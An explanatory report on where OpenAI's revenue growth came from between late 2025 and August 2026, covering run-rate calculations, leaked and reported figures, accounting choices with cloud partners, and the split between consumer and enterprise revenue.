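# Where OpenAI's revenue growth came from between late 2025 and August 2026

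## What Bloomberg reported and how OpenAI makes money

OpenAI is the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT and the AI models behind it. Between the end of 2025 and August 2026, its annualised revenue, meaning one recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, roughly doubled to more than $40 billion. Most of the increase came from business customers. A substantial minority came from individuals paying for ChatGPT, and little came from advertising, which OpenAI started only in 2026. The public figures do not separate what companies pay for ChatGPT plans from what they pay to use OpenAI's models in their own software, through an interface called the API.

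The evidence for ranking business customers first comes largely from two executives. *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini, 2026) cites a CNBC report that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told investors in August that the company now made more money from business customers than from consumers. *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told a conference in November that most of its current revenue came from business customers. If consumers still brought in more at the end of 2025 and businesses had overtaken them by August, businesses must have supplied more than half of the two groups' combined revenue growth over that period. Both executives spoke while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, so neither was a neutral source.

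### The report of 13 August 2026

Bloomberg reported on 13 August 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year. It cited anonymous people familiar with OpenAI's performance, and OpenAI declined to comment. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears*, published the next day, gives the fullest summary of the report. It says revenue was running at about twice the pace at the end of 2025. Growth in OpenAI's coding software accounted for part of the acceleration, and subscription sales and a new advertising business also contributed. The core consumer business was still growing.

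Bloomberg's sources gave no dollar amounts for these drivers. Of the coverage, Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Projects $40 Billion in Annualized Revenue as IPO Nears, Accelerating Growth* comes closest to ranking them. It puts somewhat more weight on coding, which it says had a significant effect, and treats subscriptions and advertising as further contributors.

The story included some firmer numbers from an internal message in which Brockman told staff about a new hire. He wrote that the run rate had risen more than 20% in July. Revenue from business customers grew faster, rising 32% in the same month, according to Asia Business Daily. July's overall growth was much faster than the monthly average for 2026. At 20% a month, revenue doubles in under four months, whereas OpenAI's took more than seven.

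Outlets that repeated the story disagreed on whether OpenAI's revenue run rate had already reached $40 billion. Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026) reported that it was about to pass that mark, while PYMNTS reported that it already had. PYMNTS's account has better support because The Information, a technology news site, also reported that the run rate had passed $40 billion by mid-August.

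Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, relays a later and more important correction, which a person with knowledge of the figure gave to The Information. According to this person, the $40 billion included revenue that OpenAI used to receive when Microsoft sold OpenAI's models to customers of its Azure cloud service. OpenAI stopped receiving that money around April 2026, when the two companies revised their commercial agreement. The August figure therefore overstated OpenAI's own revenue, by an amount that remains unclear. The correction may affect the reported doubling less than the $40 billion figure itself. OpenAI still received the Azure money at the end of 2025, so including it at both dates at least makes the figures comparable.

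"About double" is also rounded. The Information put the run rate at $21.4 billion at the end of 2025, so reaching $40 billion is an 87% increase.

### What a run rate measures

The calculation is simple:

annualised revenue run rate = revenue in one recent month × 12

A month with revenue of $3.33 billion gives a run rate of $40 billion, which is that month's revenue multiplied by 12. The run rate equals a year's revenue only if every month brings in the same amount, and the two numbers differ widely for a company growing as fast as OpenAI.

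Suppose a company's monthly revenue rises in equal steps from $1.67 billion in December to $3.33 billion in August. Its annual run rate doubles from $20 billion to $40 billion, but its revenue from January to August is only about $21 billion. If monthly revenue then stays flat through December, the company's revenue for the year will be about $34 billion, $6 billion less than its August run rate.

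Annualizing a single month's revenue also counts any large one-off payment or unusually busy few weeks twelve times. Analysts think the measure is sometimes misleading, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, though it remains popular with fast-growing technology companies.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI annualises revenue from a calendar month or from four weeks. Ben's Bites' *Sources*, a link post that summarises a story from The Information, says OpenAI multiplies the last four weeks' revenue by twelve. Taken literally, that covers 336 days and would understate a steady year's revenue by about 8%. But the post is weak evidence for an accounting detail, and "four weeks" may just be a loose way of saying "month".

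Journalists and companies often call the same number annual recurring revenue, or ARR. Strictly, ARR is the yearly value of continuing subscriptions and contracts, which a company can expect to collect unless customers cancel. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, uses "annual recurring revenue" and "annualized revenue run rate" for the same OpenAI figure. The two measures differ for OpenAI because a good part of its income depends on how much customers use its models each month, and customers can use them less without cancelling anything.

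### What OpenAI sells

OpenAI has four main ways of charging.

| Product | Who pays | What sets the charge |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT plans for individuals | People with their own ChatGPT account | A monthly fee; dearer plans allow heavier use. A free version exists alongside them |
| ChatGPT plans for businesses | Employers and other organisations | A fee per seat, which is one employee's access; large customers negotiate their own contracts |
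| API | Companies and developers whose software calls OpenAI's models | The number of tokens (short words or parts of words) that a model reads and writes, at a price that differs by model |
| Advertising in ChatGPT | Advertisers | How often an advertisement appears, or how often users click on it |

Subscriptions were OpenAI's established business in late 2025. Fortune (2026) reported in February that strong subscription sales to consumers and businesses supported OpenAI's long-range revenue forecast, and that the company had only recently begun testing ads on some users.

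Subscription and API revenue grow in different ways. Subscription revenue rises when more people or employees sign up, when they move to a more expensive plan, or when OpenAI raises its fees. A company does not pay twice the seat price for an employee who asks ChatGPT twice as many questions. API revenue is the number of tokens multiplied by the price per token, so it follows usage directly and can jump within a month when a customer launches a new product. Benzinga's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push* cites an index in which prices for leading American models fell by almost a quarter between mid-July and mid-August 2026. Price cuts reduce API revenue unless usage rises enough to make up for them. After a cut of a quarter, a seller needs to sell a third more tokens to keep its revenue unchanged.

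Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing and editing software, has no row in the table because OpenAI sells it in several of these ways. A freelance programmer can get Codex with a personal ChatGPT plan, an employee can get it with a company seat, and a software firm can pay for coding work by the token. Adding Codex revenue to subscription and API revenue would therefore count some of the money twice.

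Bloomberg's list of drivers has the same problem. When a company buys 500 more seats so that its engineers can use Codex, the revenue counts as growth in both coding software and subscriptions. The list therefore can't be used to divide the $40 billion into parts, and is best read as a set of reasons customers were spending more.

Codex also makes it harder to separate consumer revenue from business revenue. OpenAI presumably counts a programmer who buys a personal plan as a consumer, even if they use it mainly at work. OpenAI usually calls its business customers "enterprise", but its executives have not made clear in public whether that term covers all API sales, including those to individual developers. ChatGPT Work, the agent for office tasks that OpenAI introduced in 2026, is easier to classify because OpenAI sells it to businesses. PYMNTS reports that demand for both ChatGPT Work and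 Codex had risen sharply by August.

OpenAI also has to decide how much of a customer's payment to count as revenue when it sells through other companies' cloud services. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, illustrates the choice with an example from the accounting professor Francine McKenna, in which a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for an AI service. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with American accounting rules, and the choice between them depends on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the service. The Reuters report instead says that OpenAI leaves out sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds altogether. Under either description,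 OpenAI reports less revenue than it would using Anthropic's method.

### Why the record consists of leaks and remarks

OpenAI is a private company and has no duty to publish accounts. In June 2026 it took a first step towards doing so by submitting a confidential S-1, the registration statement that American law requires before a company first sells shares to the public (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever*, 2026). It announced the submission on 8 June, saying "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it" (Bonifacic, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*, 2026). It had made no final decision on timing (Wehner, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, 2026).

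A confidential filing lets the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, review a company's accounts without investors or competitors seeing them. The company doesn't have to publish the filing until shortly before it starts marketing the shares. OpenAI had not reached that stage by the start of December 2026, and its expected listing date had slipped. Friar told employees on 19 August that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, if not sooner, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026). By 1 December the company expected to list in the first half of 2027, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported.

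Forlini could take Anthropic's revenue figures from its filing, which became public in October 2026. They include $16.3 billion for the first six months of the year and annual totals back to 2023. For OpenAI, she had to rely on leaks and executives' comments. A public OpenAI prospectus would have to divide revenue into categories and would replace today's estimates, but the company would have some freedom in choosing the categories and might still not show API sales separately.

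Until then, the public gets only partial numbers from a few sources. OpenAI gives figures to investors, and some of those investors talk to reporters. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* relies on a person familiar with what the company had told investors. Executives also share figures with staff or at conferences, usually growth rates without dollar amounts. The company's own posts tend to count customers. In October, OpenAI announced that 100,000 advertisers had signed up for ChatGPT ads, which doesn't measure how much they spend.

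Revenue figures can be distorted as they are passed on, and one was within weeks of the Bloomberg story. On 29 September, Mills reported that OpenAI's run rate was nearing $70 billion, after growing more than 70% since the start of July. On 8 October, the Financial Times put the September run rate at just under $50 billion.

Reports differ on how to explain the missing $20 billion. Sources told Mills that the higher number was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, which counts partners' sales in full. Dina cites a different explanation from The Information, that one unnamed investor produced the estimate after Friar said the run rate had grown 70% between the end of June and the end of September. The arithmetic gives this second explanation some support. Adding 70% to $40 billion gives $68 billion, but $40 billion was the figure for mid-August, when much of that growth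 had already happened, so the investor may have applied the right growth rate to the wrong starting point. It is also unclear whether OpenAI had any part in the error. Reuters reported that the company had indicated the $70 billion figure to investors, while a source told CNN that the number did not come from OpenAI.

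## How the run rate rose, and whether quarterly revenue supports it

OpenAI's quarterly revenue broadly supports the reported rise in its run rate, from $21.4 billion at the end of 2025 to about $40 billion in mid-August 2026. The August figure was perhaps one or two billion dollars too high, because it included money from Microsoft that OpenAI no longer received. Between a third and a little over half of the increase came in the roughly six weeks after the end of June.

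### The reported run rates

Friar said that OpenAI's annualised revenue topped $20 billion in 2025, up from roughly $6 billion the year before (Ghaffary, 2026, *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*). The Information reported a more precise figure for the end of 2025, $21.4 billion, from a person familiar with the number, who also said that the run rate had passed $25 billion by the end of February (RTÉ, *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualised revenue*).

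A figure of $2 billion a month also circulated in the first half of 2026. Mawson (2026), in *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question*, credits it to the research company Klover.ai and equates it with about $25 billion a year, though twelve times $2 billion is $24 billion. Her article appeared in June, but the figure fits March better, since OpenAI's revenue averaged $1.9 billion a month from January to March and $2.2 billion from April to June. The $24 billion total is probably lower because the monthly figure was rounded, not because revenue fell after February.

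OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar said that July 2025 was the company's first month with $1 billion in revenue, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar Says AI Boom ‘Just Getting Started’*. That matches the $12 billion run rate Muppidi reported in *OpenAI Hits $12 Billion in Annualized Revenue*. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI companies, put the run rate at $13 billion by August 2025.

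| Date | Run rate | Who gave the figure | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $12 billion | Friar (a $1 billion month); a person who spoke to OpenAI executives | PYMNTS; Muppidi |
| August 2025 | $13 billion | Epoch AI's company data | Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | Above $20 billion | Friar | Ghaffary |
| End of 2025 | $21.4 billion | The Information's source | RTÉ |
| End of February 2026 | Above $25 billion | The Information's source | RTÉ |
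| About March 2026 | $24 billion ($2 billion a month) | Klover.ai | Mawson |
| Mid-August 2026 | Above $40 billion, after a rise of more than 20% in July | Bloomberg's sources; Brockman for July's growth | PYMNTS |

Whether $40 billion is "double" depends on the starting figure. The table below shows the calculation for Friar's figure, The Information's figure, and the $2 billion a month that some reports gave for the end of 2025.

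| Run rate at the end of 2025 | $40 billion as a multiple | Added run rate |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 2.0 | $20 billion |
| $21.4 billion | 1.87 | $18.6 billion |
| $24 billion | 1.67 | $16 billion |

The doubling took about seven and a half months, not a year as some coverage said. Over the full year from August 2025, the run rate roughly tripled, from $13 billion to $40 billion. That is close to the growth of 3.2 times a year that Epoch AI had calculated for the period between the end of 2023 and August 2025. After a slow first half of 2026, faster growth that summer brought the run rate back to its earlier trend.

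### The leaked accounts for 2025

In June 2026 the independent journalist Ed Zitron obtained OpenAI's audited financial statements, which the Financial Times verified. They are the most reliable figures available for 2025. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025* puts revenue at $13.07 billion, up from $3.7 billion in 2024. Costs were $34 billion, which left an operating loss of $20.9 billion.

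Zitron's article gives no monthly revenue figure. The claim that OpenAI was already making $2 billion a month comes from other coverage of the same accounts. Traders Union's *OpenAI spending surges as IPO plans advance*, which retells the Financial Times story, says that monthly revenue reached $2 billion by the end of 2025, while TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) says that it was approaching $2 billion. TechSpot's wording is consistent with The Information's run rate of $21.4 billion, or $1.78 billion a month.

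The annual total allows a rough check of the run rate. OpenAI's revenue in the first half of 2025 was around $4.3 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's first-half revenue rises 16% to about $4.3 billion, The Information reports* (2025). Subtracting that from the annual total leaves about $8.8 billion for the second half. If monthly revenue started at $1 billion in July and grew by the same percentage each month, it had to reach about $2 billion in December for the six months to total $8.8 billion.

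This appears to favour the higher figure, but OpenAI's run rate left out some of its revenue in 2025. In June of that year, a spokesperson told CNBC that the run rate excluded licensing revenue from Microsoft and large one-time deals, according to a passage quoted on the software developer Willison's blog. Microsoft paid OpenAI $303 million in 2025, and the Japanese investment group SoftBank paid it $867 million, according to Zitron. If all of this money arrived in the second half and none of it counted towards the run rate, the same calculation gives about $1.6 billion for December, or a run rate of $19 billion.

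The accounts are therefore compatible with a starting figure of about $19 billion to $24 billion, and they don't rule out the 1.67-fold rise. The Information's $21.4 billion is the best starting figure available because it is near the middle of that range and agrees with Friar's "above $20 billion".

Dina reported that the $40 billion run rate in August included OpenAI's former income from Azure sales. If OpenAI was still excluding Microsoft revenue from its run rate at the end of 2025, comparing the two figures overstates its growth. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, still describes OpenAI's run rate as excluding Microsoft licensing revenue, which conflicts with Dina's account.

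The amount from Azure seems to be small. In 2024, when OpenAI's run rate was $3.4 billion, 5% of it came from OpenAI's cut of Azure sales, according to The Information. In 2025, the $303 million from Microsoft was 2.3% of revenue. At those shares, $0.9 billion to $2 billion of the $40 billion run rate in August would come from Azure sales. Without that revenue, the run rate would be $38 billion to $39 billion, or about 1.8 times the figure for the end of 2025.

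### Quarterly revenue in 2026

Recognised revenue is the amount a company books for a period under accounting rules. OpenAI's rose 18%, from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (Wheatley, 2026). Revenue for the two quarters totalled $12.4 billion, which is 41% more than in the second half of 2025 and nearly as much as in all of 2025.

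The two quarters' revenues, multiplied by four, give annual rates of $22.8 billion and $26.8 billion. The August run rate was about 50% higher than the second. Anthropic had a similar gap. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* gives a run rate of $65 billion at the end of July and second-quarter revenue of about $11.5 billion, which is $46 billion a year. When revenue is growing this fast, a run rate based on one recent month will always be much higher than one based on an earlier quarter.

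Growth alone doesn't easily explain the gap between OpenAI's run rate and its quarterly revenue. If the run rate for July was $40 billion, and July was 20% above June, then June's run rate was about $33 billion and the month's revenue about $2.8 billion. Subtracting that from the quarter's $6.7 billion leaves an average of less than $2 billion each for April and May, which is below the $2.1 billion that OpenAI was already making in February. Revenue would have had to fall in the spring and then jump in June.

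The likelier explanation is that $40 billion was the run rate in mid-August, two weeks after July ended. OpenAI's later statements to investors, as Dina relates them, allow a separate estimate for June. If the run rate grew 70% in the third quarter, to almost $50 billion, it was about $29 billion at the end of June, and June's revenue would have been about $2.45 billion. April and May would then have averaged $2.1 billion, in line with February, which is consistent with revenue for the quarter.

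A 20% rise in July would have taken the run rate from $29 billion to about $35 billion. Reaching $40 billion by mid-August would take a further 13% in two weeks, which is faster than July's pace. The Azure money in the August figure could account for some of the remaining increase, as could July growth somewhat above 20%. The $40 billion may also be the run rate at the end of July, since Axios attributes it to the same internal message in which Brockman gave July's growth.

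A high run rate could also come from annualising an unusually good week. According to GMT8 Press' *OpenAI's annual revenue exceeds 25 billion dollars, Anthropic closing the gap* (2026), OpenAI's run rate in February would have been around $30 billion if the company had annualised only its best recent week, a fifth more than the $25 billion it got from four weeks. Nothing suggests that Bloomberg's sources did this in August, and the higher September figure makes it unlikely.

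A broader check is to convert the run rates into quarterly revenue and compare the result with what OpenAI booked. The calculation below assumes smooth growth from $21.4 billion in December to $25 billion in February and $29.4 billion in June, then 20% growth in July and a steady climb to $50 billion in September. It divides each month's run rate by twelve and adds up the months in each quarter. The third-quarter revenue figure of $10 billion comes from The Information.

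| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue implied by the run rates (calculated) | Recognised revenue | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $6.2 billion | $5.7 billion | 8% lower |
| Second | $7.1 billion | $6.7 billion | 5% lower |
| Third | $10.6 billion | $10 billion | 6% lower |

Recognised revenue is slightly lower each time than the run rates imply. Rounding and the assumption of smooth growth could each explain part of the difference. The run rates may also describe the last days of a month, when revenue is higher than the month's average. The difference is too steady to have created the growth, because errors of similar size largely cancel out when two periods are compared.

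The figures in the table also fit better if OpenAI calculates its run rate by multiplying a calendar month's revenue by twelve, rather than four weeks' revenue. If it used four weeks, actual revenue should be about 9% higher than the run rates imply, and the shortfall in the table would grow to between 13% and 15%.

Recognised revenue also nearly doubled. If revenue grew steadily through the second half of 2025, as assumed above, it was about $5.3 billion in the fourth quarter, and the third quarter of 2026 was about 1.9 times as large. This estimate is rough, but it doesn't depend on any run rate from 2026.

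If the run rate was $29 billion in June, it rose by about $8 billion in the first six months of 2026 and by almost $11 billion in the following six weeks. If it was $33 billion, more than a third of the total increase still came in those six weeks. Few people outside OpenAI expected this acceleration. In *An Eye on OpenAI*, a note for the financial data company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) argued on 2 June that OpenAI could meet its full-year revenue target of about $30 billion only if growth sped up in the second half, and saw nothing in the data to suggest that it would. OpenAI had booked $22.4 billion by the end of September, so fourth-quarter revenue of $7.6 billion, well below the third quarter's, would be enough to meet the target.

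Growth accelerated suddenly in July, so products that grew steadily from January can explain only part of the doubling.

### What Friar told staff on 29 July

At an OpenAI all-hands meeting on 29 July, Friar told employees that annualised recurring revenue in July had already exceeded the total for the second quarter, according to a partial transcript that CNBC reviewed and Quartz reported. She added that the second quarter had itself been good.

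The remark is confusing because it compares an annual rate with a "total" for three months. Taken literally, the comparison is true but uninformative, because OpenAI's run rate had been above $6.7 billion, its second-quarter revenue, for more than a year. If she meant that the run rate was higher in July than in the spring, she was saying only that revenue had grown. She can't have meant that OpenAI earned more in July than in the whole second quarter, since that would require more than $6.7 billion in one month, a run rate above $80 billion.

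The remark makes more sense if Friar meant *added* run rate, so that OpenAI added more in July than in April, May and June combined. A 20% rise from $29 billion adds about $6 billion. The run rate rose from $25 billion at the end of February to $29 billion at the end of June, so OpenAI probably added no more than about $4 billion in the second quarter. With the higher June estimate of $33 billion, OpenAI would have added $6.7 billion in July, and the claim holds only if the run rate was already above about $26.6 billion at the end of March, which is also possible.

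*OpenAI年化收入提速，CFO内部喊话*, an article by 赵 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the same interpretation but reaches a conclusion that can't be right. It cites an estimate that the run rate rose by $17 billion during the second quarter, from $25 billion to $42 billion, and concludes that it reached nearly $60 billion by the end of July. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's sources put the run rate at just over $40 billion, and second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion is too low for a June run rate of $42 billion. The second-quarter estimate is wrong, but Friar's comparison can still be correct.

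Friar spoke alongside Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, and they credited the growth to the GPT-5.6 models, ChatGPT Work and Codex. Taylor acknowledged that OpenAI had been catching up with Anthropic in coding. He said some heavy users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had run up very large bills and begun looking for an alternative.

This account fits the timing. According to Wheatley, OpenAI also told investors that growth had sped up since it launched new models in July, but gave them no numbers. However, a finance chief speaking to her own staff has reason to credit the company's newest products, and neither she nor Taylor put a dollar amount on any of them. The three products also overlap, since customers use GPT-5.6 through the other two. The executives' list leaves out advertising and ordinary ChatGPT subscriptions, which Bloomberg's sources included two weeks later.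 Both lists could be accurate, because the executives were explaining a strong July, while Bloomberg was describing growth since the end of 2025.

### Cloud partners and Microsoft's share

OpenAI's run rate leaves out part of the demand for its models because some customers buy them from other companies. Anthropic records the full amount that customers pay through a cloud provider, which accountants call gross counting. Mills reported that OpenAI records only its own share of some partner sales, which is called net counting.

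According to a Reuters analysis cited in the agency's report carried by KSL, Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of the revenue it earns through them, and these sales made up half its revenue in 2025. On a $100 sale, it would report $100 under gross counting and $84 under net. If half of all its sales still went through partners in July 2026, net counting would lower its total by about 8%, from $65 billion to roughly $60 billion, which would still be far ahead of OpenAI.

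The same Reuters report, however, says OpenAI leaves out sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds altogether. If so, treating Anthropic the same way would halve its run rate to about $32 billion, less than OpenAI's $40 billion. Mills's description is more believable for recognised revenue, since a company can't simply omit income from its accounts. But a run rate has no such rules, and OpenAI hasn't published its method. Until it does, comparing $40 billion directly with $65 billion is unreliable, though Anthropic was probably ahead.

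Under a separate arrangement, OpenAI owes Microsoft 20% of its revenue. The April 2026 agreement kept that rate but capped the total at $38 billion through 2030, according to Rolfes, who expects OpenAI to reach the cap around 2028. The Information noted in 2024 that OpenAI's run rate did not subtract Microsoft's share. If that is still true, OpenAI could owe Microsoft up to $8 billion a year at a run rate of $40 billion. These payments reduce how much revenue OpenAI keeps but don't affect how fast its reported revenue grows.

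Microsoft's accounts show a much larger figure, $24.1 billion of revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including revenue-share payments, according to Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*. Little of this can be the revenue share, because OpenAI's revenue over those twelve months was about $21 billion, and 20% of that is $4.2 billion. Most of the rest was presumably for computing that OpenAI bought from Microsoft. OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft were $17.2 billion in 2025, including $10.6 billion for research and development, according to Zitron.

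The April agreement may also have shifted some revenue between the two companies. Microsoft can still resell OpenAI's models, but OpenAI no longer earns anything from those sales. A business that moved from Azure to OpenAI's own API after April would have added its whole bill to OpenAI's revenue, even if it spent no more on AI than before. Moving the other way would have reduced OpenAI's revenue. Neither company has disclosed how many customers switched.

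## How the increase divides between consumers and businesses

Business customers accounted for about 60% of the rise in OpenAI's run rate between the end of 2025 and mid-August 2026, and consumers for about 40%. Consumers probably contributed slightly more than half of the growth up to June, but businesses contributed about three quarters of the growth in July and early August. OpenAI has not published these percentages, which are estimates based on the run rates and a few remarks by Friar about how revenue was split.

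### The shareholder meeting of 14 August

On Friday 14 August 2026, Friar told shareholders that OpenAI now earned more from businesses than from consumers. "We entered the year at 60-40," she said, with consumers at 60, and enterprise revenue had since grown much faster than the company expected. The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT* attributes the account to a person at the meeting. 凤凰网's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC's report on the meeting, adds that CNBC saw the slides.

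Friar had told CNBC earlier in the year that consumer and enterprise revenue would be equal by the end of 2026, so enterprise passed consumer more than four months early. Enterprise had more than half of revenue, but the exact percentages are not public.

Friar had good reason to offer shareholders encouraging news at the meeting. Denise Dresser, OpenAI's revenue chief, had left the day before, after eight months in the job, and another senior executive, Brad Lightcap, had announced his departure that week. A company preparing to go public takes a serious legal risk if it gives shareholders a false figure, so if the figure is misleading, the more likely reason is that OpenAI chose a flattering month or definition.

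Consumers' share of revenue had been falling since 2025. In September of that year, an OpenAI executive told a Goldman Sachs conference that revenue was roughly 70% consumer and 30% enterprise, according to Briefly's *Top OpenAI exec dishes at a Goldman Sachs conference*. At the August 2025 run rate of $13 billion, enterprise revenue was about $3.9 billion. By the end of the year, it was 40% of $21.4 billion, or $8.6 billion, so it had more than doubled in about four months.

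Enterprise's share of revenue then seems to have stopped rising for a while. In a report on an online event that Dresser hosted around the second quarter of 2026, the trade publication Cloud Wars still put the share at 40% and expected it to reach 50% by the end of the year. The 40% might have been the January figure repeated, but OpenAI's later results also suggest that the share barely moved before the summer.

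### What OpenAI counts as enterprise

"Enterprise" almost certainly includes the API. Friar's percentages add up to 100, as did those from September 2025, so there is no third category. At the 2025 conference, the executive also mentioned about 4 million developers building on OpenAI's platform and about 5 million paid seats for businesses. Revenue from those developers must count as either consumer or enterprise, and companies that pay for tokens fit poorly in the consumer category, which The Next Web describes as ChatGPT subscribers. *OpenAI企业业务“势头强劲”， CFO：7月环比增长32%*, by 杨 on Wallstreetcn, also treats company subscriptions and the API as parts of the enterprise business.

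Individual developers are harder to classify. They may count as consumers when they buy a personal ChatGPT plan and as enterprise customers when they pay for the API.

Advertising could count as either consumer or business revenue, since businesses buy the ads and consumers see them. Its run rate was approaching $1 billion in August, about 5% of the total increase. Enterprise contributed more of the increase than consumers did, whichever side OpenAI counts advertising on.

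### The smallest share that businesses can have supplied

Friar's two statements imply a minimum for the enterprise share of the increase. In what follows, R0 is the run rate at the end of 2025 and R1 is the run rate in August.

1. Enterprise revenue started at 40% of the total, or 0.4 × R0.
2. By August it was at least half of the total, or 0.5 × R1.
3. It therefore rose by at least 0.5 × R1 − 0.4 × R0.
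4. The whole run rate rose by R1 − R0.

Dividing the third line by the fourth gives the minimum:

enterprise share of the increase ≥ (0.5 × R1 − 0.4 × R0) / (R1 − R0)

If total revenue rose from $21.4 billion to $40 billion, enterprise revenue rose from about $8.6 billion to at least $20 billion. Enterprise therefore accounted for at least $11.4 billion, or 61%, of the $18.6 billion increase. Consumer revenue rose from $12.8 billion to at most $20 billion, an increase of no more than $7.2 billion.

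The accounts for 2025 leave some doubt about the starting figure, but it makes little difference to the result.

| Run rate at the end of 2025 | Enterprise revenue at that date | Least that enterprise added | Most that consumers added | Minimum enterprise share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $8 billion | $12 billion | $8 billion | 60% |
| $21.4 billion | $8.6 billion | $11.4 billion | $7.2 billion | 61% |
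| $24 billion | $9.6 billion | $10.4 billion | $5.6 billion | 65% |

The formula can also be written as 0.5 + 0.1 × R0 / (R1 − R0), which shows why the minimum is always above one half. To reach an even split, enterprise had to supply half of the new revenue plus an amount equal to 10% of the starting revenue, because it started ten percentage points short. The less total revenue grew, the larger that second amount is as a share of the growth, so the higher starting figure gives a higher percentage.

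Friar's 60-40 split was presumably rounded. If the true split was 58-42, the minimum falls to 59%, and if it was 62-38, the minimum rises to 64%.

The former Azure income in the August figure, presumably counted as enterprise revenue, has a slightly larger effect. Removing between $0.9 billion and $2 billion lowers the minimum to between 57% and 61%, depending on the amount removed and on whether the end-of-2025 figure also included Azure income.

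The estimate could also be too low, because "more than half" might mean well over half. Each extra percentage point of enterprise share in August moves $0.4 billion, or about two points of the increase, from consumers to businesses. If enterprise had 55% of revenue, it was bringing in $22 billion and had supplied 72% of the increase, while consumers had added $5.2 billion.

### Why the split in August was probably close to even

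OpenAI's results for the third quarter make 55% unlikely. The company told investors on 10 November that its revenue from July to September was $10 billion, almost 50% more than in the previous quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Friar said that enterprise revenue had doubled from the second quarter and consumer revenue had grown 20%, which left the two almost equal, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026).

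These statements are consistent with the second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion that the Wall Street Journal reported in the summer. An even split of $10 billion gives $5 billion each for consumers and enterprise. Halving the enterprise figure gives $2.5 billion for the second quarter, and dividing the consumer figure by 1.2 gives $4.2 billion, for a total of $6.7 billion.

| | Second quarter (calculated) | Third quarter | Increase | Share of the increase |
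|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | $2.5 billion | $5 billion | $2.5 billion | 75% |
| Consumer | $4.2 billion | $5 billion | $0.8 billion | 25% |
| Total | $6.7 billion | $10 billion | $3.3 billion | 100% |

Enterprise revenue was growing much faster than consumer revenue throughout the third quarter. If the two were equal over the whole quarter, enterprise must have been behind in early July and ahead by late September, and it probably overtook consumer near the middle of the quarter, 15 August. Friar spoke the day before, so her claim is believable, but enterprise can't have been far ahead at the time. The Azure money may even have determined which was larger, since both were near $20 billion and a difference of a billion or two could change the order.

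The minimum of 61% is therefore also a reasonable central estimate. Recognised revenue gives almost the same answer without using any run rate from 2026. OpenAI's revenue in the fourth quarter of 2025 was roughly $5.3 billion, and the 40% enterprise share of that was $2.1 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, enterprise revenue was $5 billion. Enterprise therefore accounted for $2.9 billion of the $4.7 billion total increase, or about 61%. The period is slightly different because it runs to the end of September, and the $5.3 billion is an estimate.

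The table implies that enterprise supplied only 37% of revenue in the second quarter, slightly less than the 40% at the start of the year. Rounding could account for the fall, but it is unlikely to hide a large rise. If enterprise had supplied 45% of second-quarter revenue, or $3 billion, doubling would have taken it to $6 billion in the third quarter, well above half of that quarter's revenue. Business and consumer spending therefore grew at about the same rate between January and the spring.

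### Growth in July

Accounts of the August meeting also give two growth rates for July, 20% and 32%. All of them say revenue from business customers grew 32%. The Next Web says the 20% was growth in OpenAI's total revenue, but 凤凰网, citing the slides that CNBC saw, says it was growth in consumer revenue.

The 20% was growth for OpenAI as a whole. According to 杨, Friar later told a Goldman Sachs conference that OpenAI's overall run rate had grown 20% from June to July and its enterprise revenue 32%. Brockman's message to staff also gave "more than 20%" for the whole company. If consumer revenue had grown 20% and enterprise revenue 32%, the total would have grown by about 25%, which is consistent with Brockman's wording but not with Friar's.

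The third-quarter results also support this. Third-quarter consumer revenue was 20% higher than in the second quarter. If it had jumped 20% in July, it would have had to stay flat through August and September, and all of the growth in those two months would have had to come from enterprise. The two 20% figures are separate and match only by coincidence.

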